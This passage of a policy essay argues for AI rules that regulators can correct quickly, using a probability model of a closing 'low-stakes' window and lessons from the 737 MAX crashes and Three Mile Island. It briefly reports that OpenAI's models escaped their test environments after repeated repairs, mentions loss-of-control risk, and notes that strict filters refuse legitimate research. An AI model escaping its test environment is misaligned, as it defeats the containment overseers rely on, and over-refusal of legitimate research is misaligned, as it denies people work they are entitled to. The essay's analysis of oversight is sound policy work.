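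Licence conditions would be faster still. If a company needed a licence to run its most capable models, a regulator could add a condition within days of an incident, such as live monitoring of every hacking test. But the licensing law would have to pass first, which would take a year at California's pace. Companies and testers can write technical standards without such a law and revise them as often as they like, but nobody has to follow a standard until a law or a contract requires it.

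When a regulator can act faster, other people have less time to spot a bad rule before it takes effect. Companies with good lawyers may also find it easier to influence a small agency than a legislature. Automatic expiry dates would help with both problems, because the regulator would have to defend each rule again after, say, a year.

### The objection that no single date exists

One reasonable objection is that the low-stakes period has no single end date. A software company that fixes its products within days is safe from attacks that would ruin a small clinic. The risks from hacking, biology and loss of control also have different timetables. Even within one domain, the danger increases gradually, so nobody will be able to name the month in which the period ended.

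This is correct, but the estimate doesn't need a single date. A planner can work with the chance that the window in some domain closes in any given month. Suppose that chance is a steady 3%:

1. The chance that the window stays open for a six-month round is 0.97⁶, or about 83%.
2. The chance that it stays open for a three-year round is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%.
3. At 1% a month, the same figures are about 94% and 70%.

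The monthly figures are invented, and a real risk would probably rise over time. But under any such assumption, a short round is more likely to finish than a long one. So a government can prefer rules that it can correct quickly, even if it hasn't agreed on when the danger will arrive.

A rehearsal needs observable results as well as time. In biology, officials may see none for years, so a rule that depends on correcting mistakes would be a bad choice there even if plenty of time remained.

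### Learning when failures are already deadly

Aviation and nuclear regulators learn from experience even though a failure can kill many people. If AI regulators could do the same, the end of the low-stakes period would matter less.

A quick correction failed to prevent a second crash of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after the aircraft's software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. Within days regulators around the world had grounded every 737 MAX. American authorities did not let it carry passengers again until some 20 months later, after Boeing had redesigned the software.

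The regulators' first rule was inadequate, and people died before the regulators replaced it. They could still learn from the crashes because each had a limited death toll and they could ground the whole fleet. A developer can withdraw a closed model in much the same way, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once its weights are public.

The worst nuclear accidents are too rare and too terrible to learn from, so the industry has to rely more on near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators misread the situation. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. In March 1979 much the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the reactor's core. The commission that investigated for President Carter found that engineers had understood the danger after Davis-Besse, but no clear warning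 had reached the operators who needed it. The industry then set up an institute to share such lessons between plants and improved its simulator training.

Three Mile Island also caused little harm outside the plant because the containment building held, which is a large part of why the industry could learn from it. AI developers have no comparably strong barrier. OpenAI's models found ways out of its test environments even after two rounds of repairs.

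AI regulators can copy some of this now. A government could require developers to share near misses with one another, as Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic did voluntarily in July. It could also hold drills, which teach people about high-stakes failures without their having to suffer one. For example, an official could order a developer to withdraw a model from a test region or cut off the model's internet access, and time the response.

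The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year with aircraft that stay in service for decades, so a lesson about one type stays useful for years. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, and a lesson about one model's misbehaviour may not apply to the next. Lessons about people and organisations, such as who can stop a test at night, should last longer.

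Nuclear regulators also start with strict rules and relax them later, rather than starting with light rules and tightening them after accidents. They license a reactor under conservative limits, and American regulators have later allowed many plants to raise their output, based partly on years of operating records. A biological safeguard could work this way. Developers would begin with strict filters and narrow access, and a regulator would relax them for particular users or topics as laboratory trials and monitoring records showed that it was safe. The mistakes in such a rehearsal would mostly be refusals of legitimate research. These can delay a vaccine or a treatment, but officials can notice the complaints and correct the rule.
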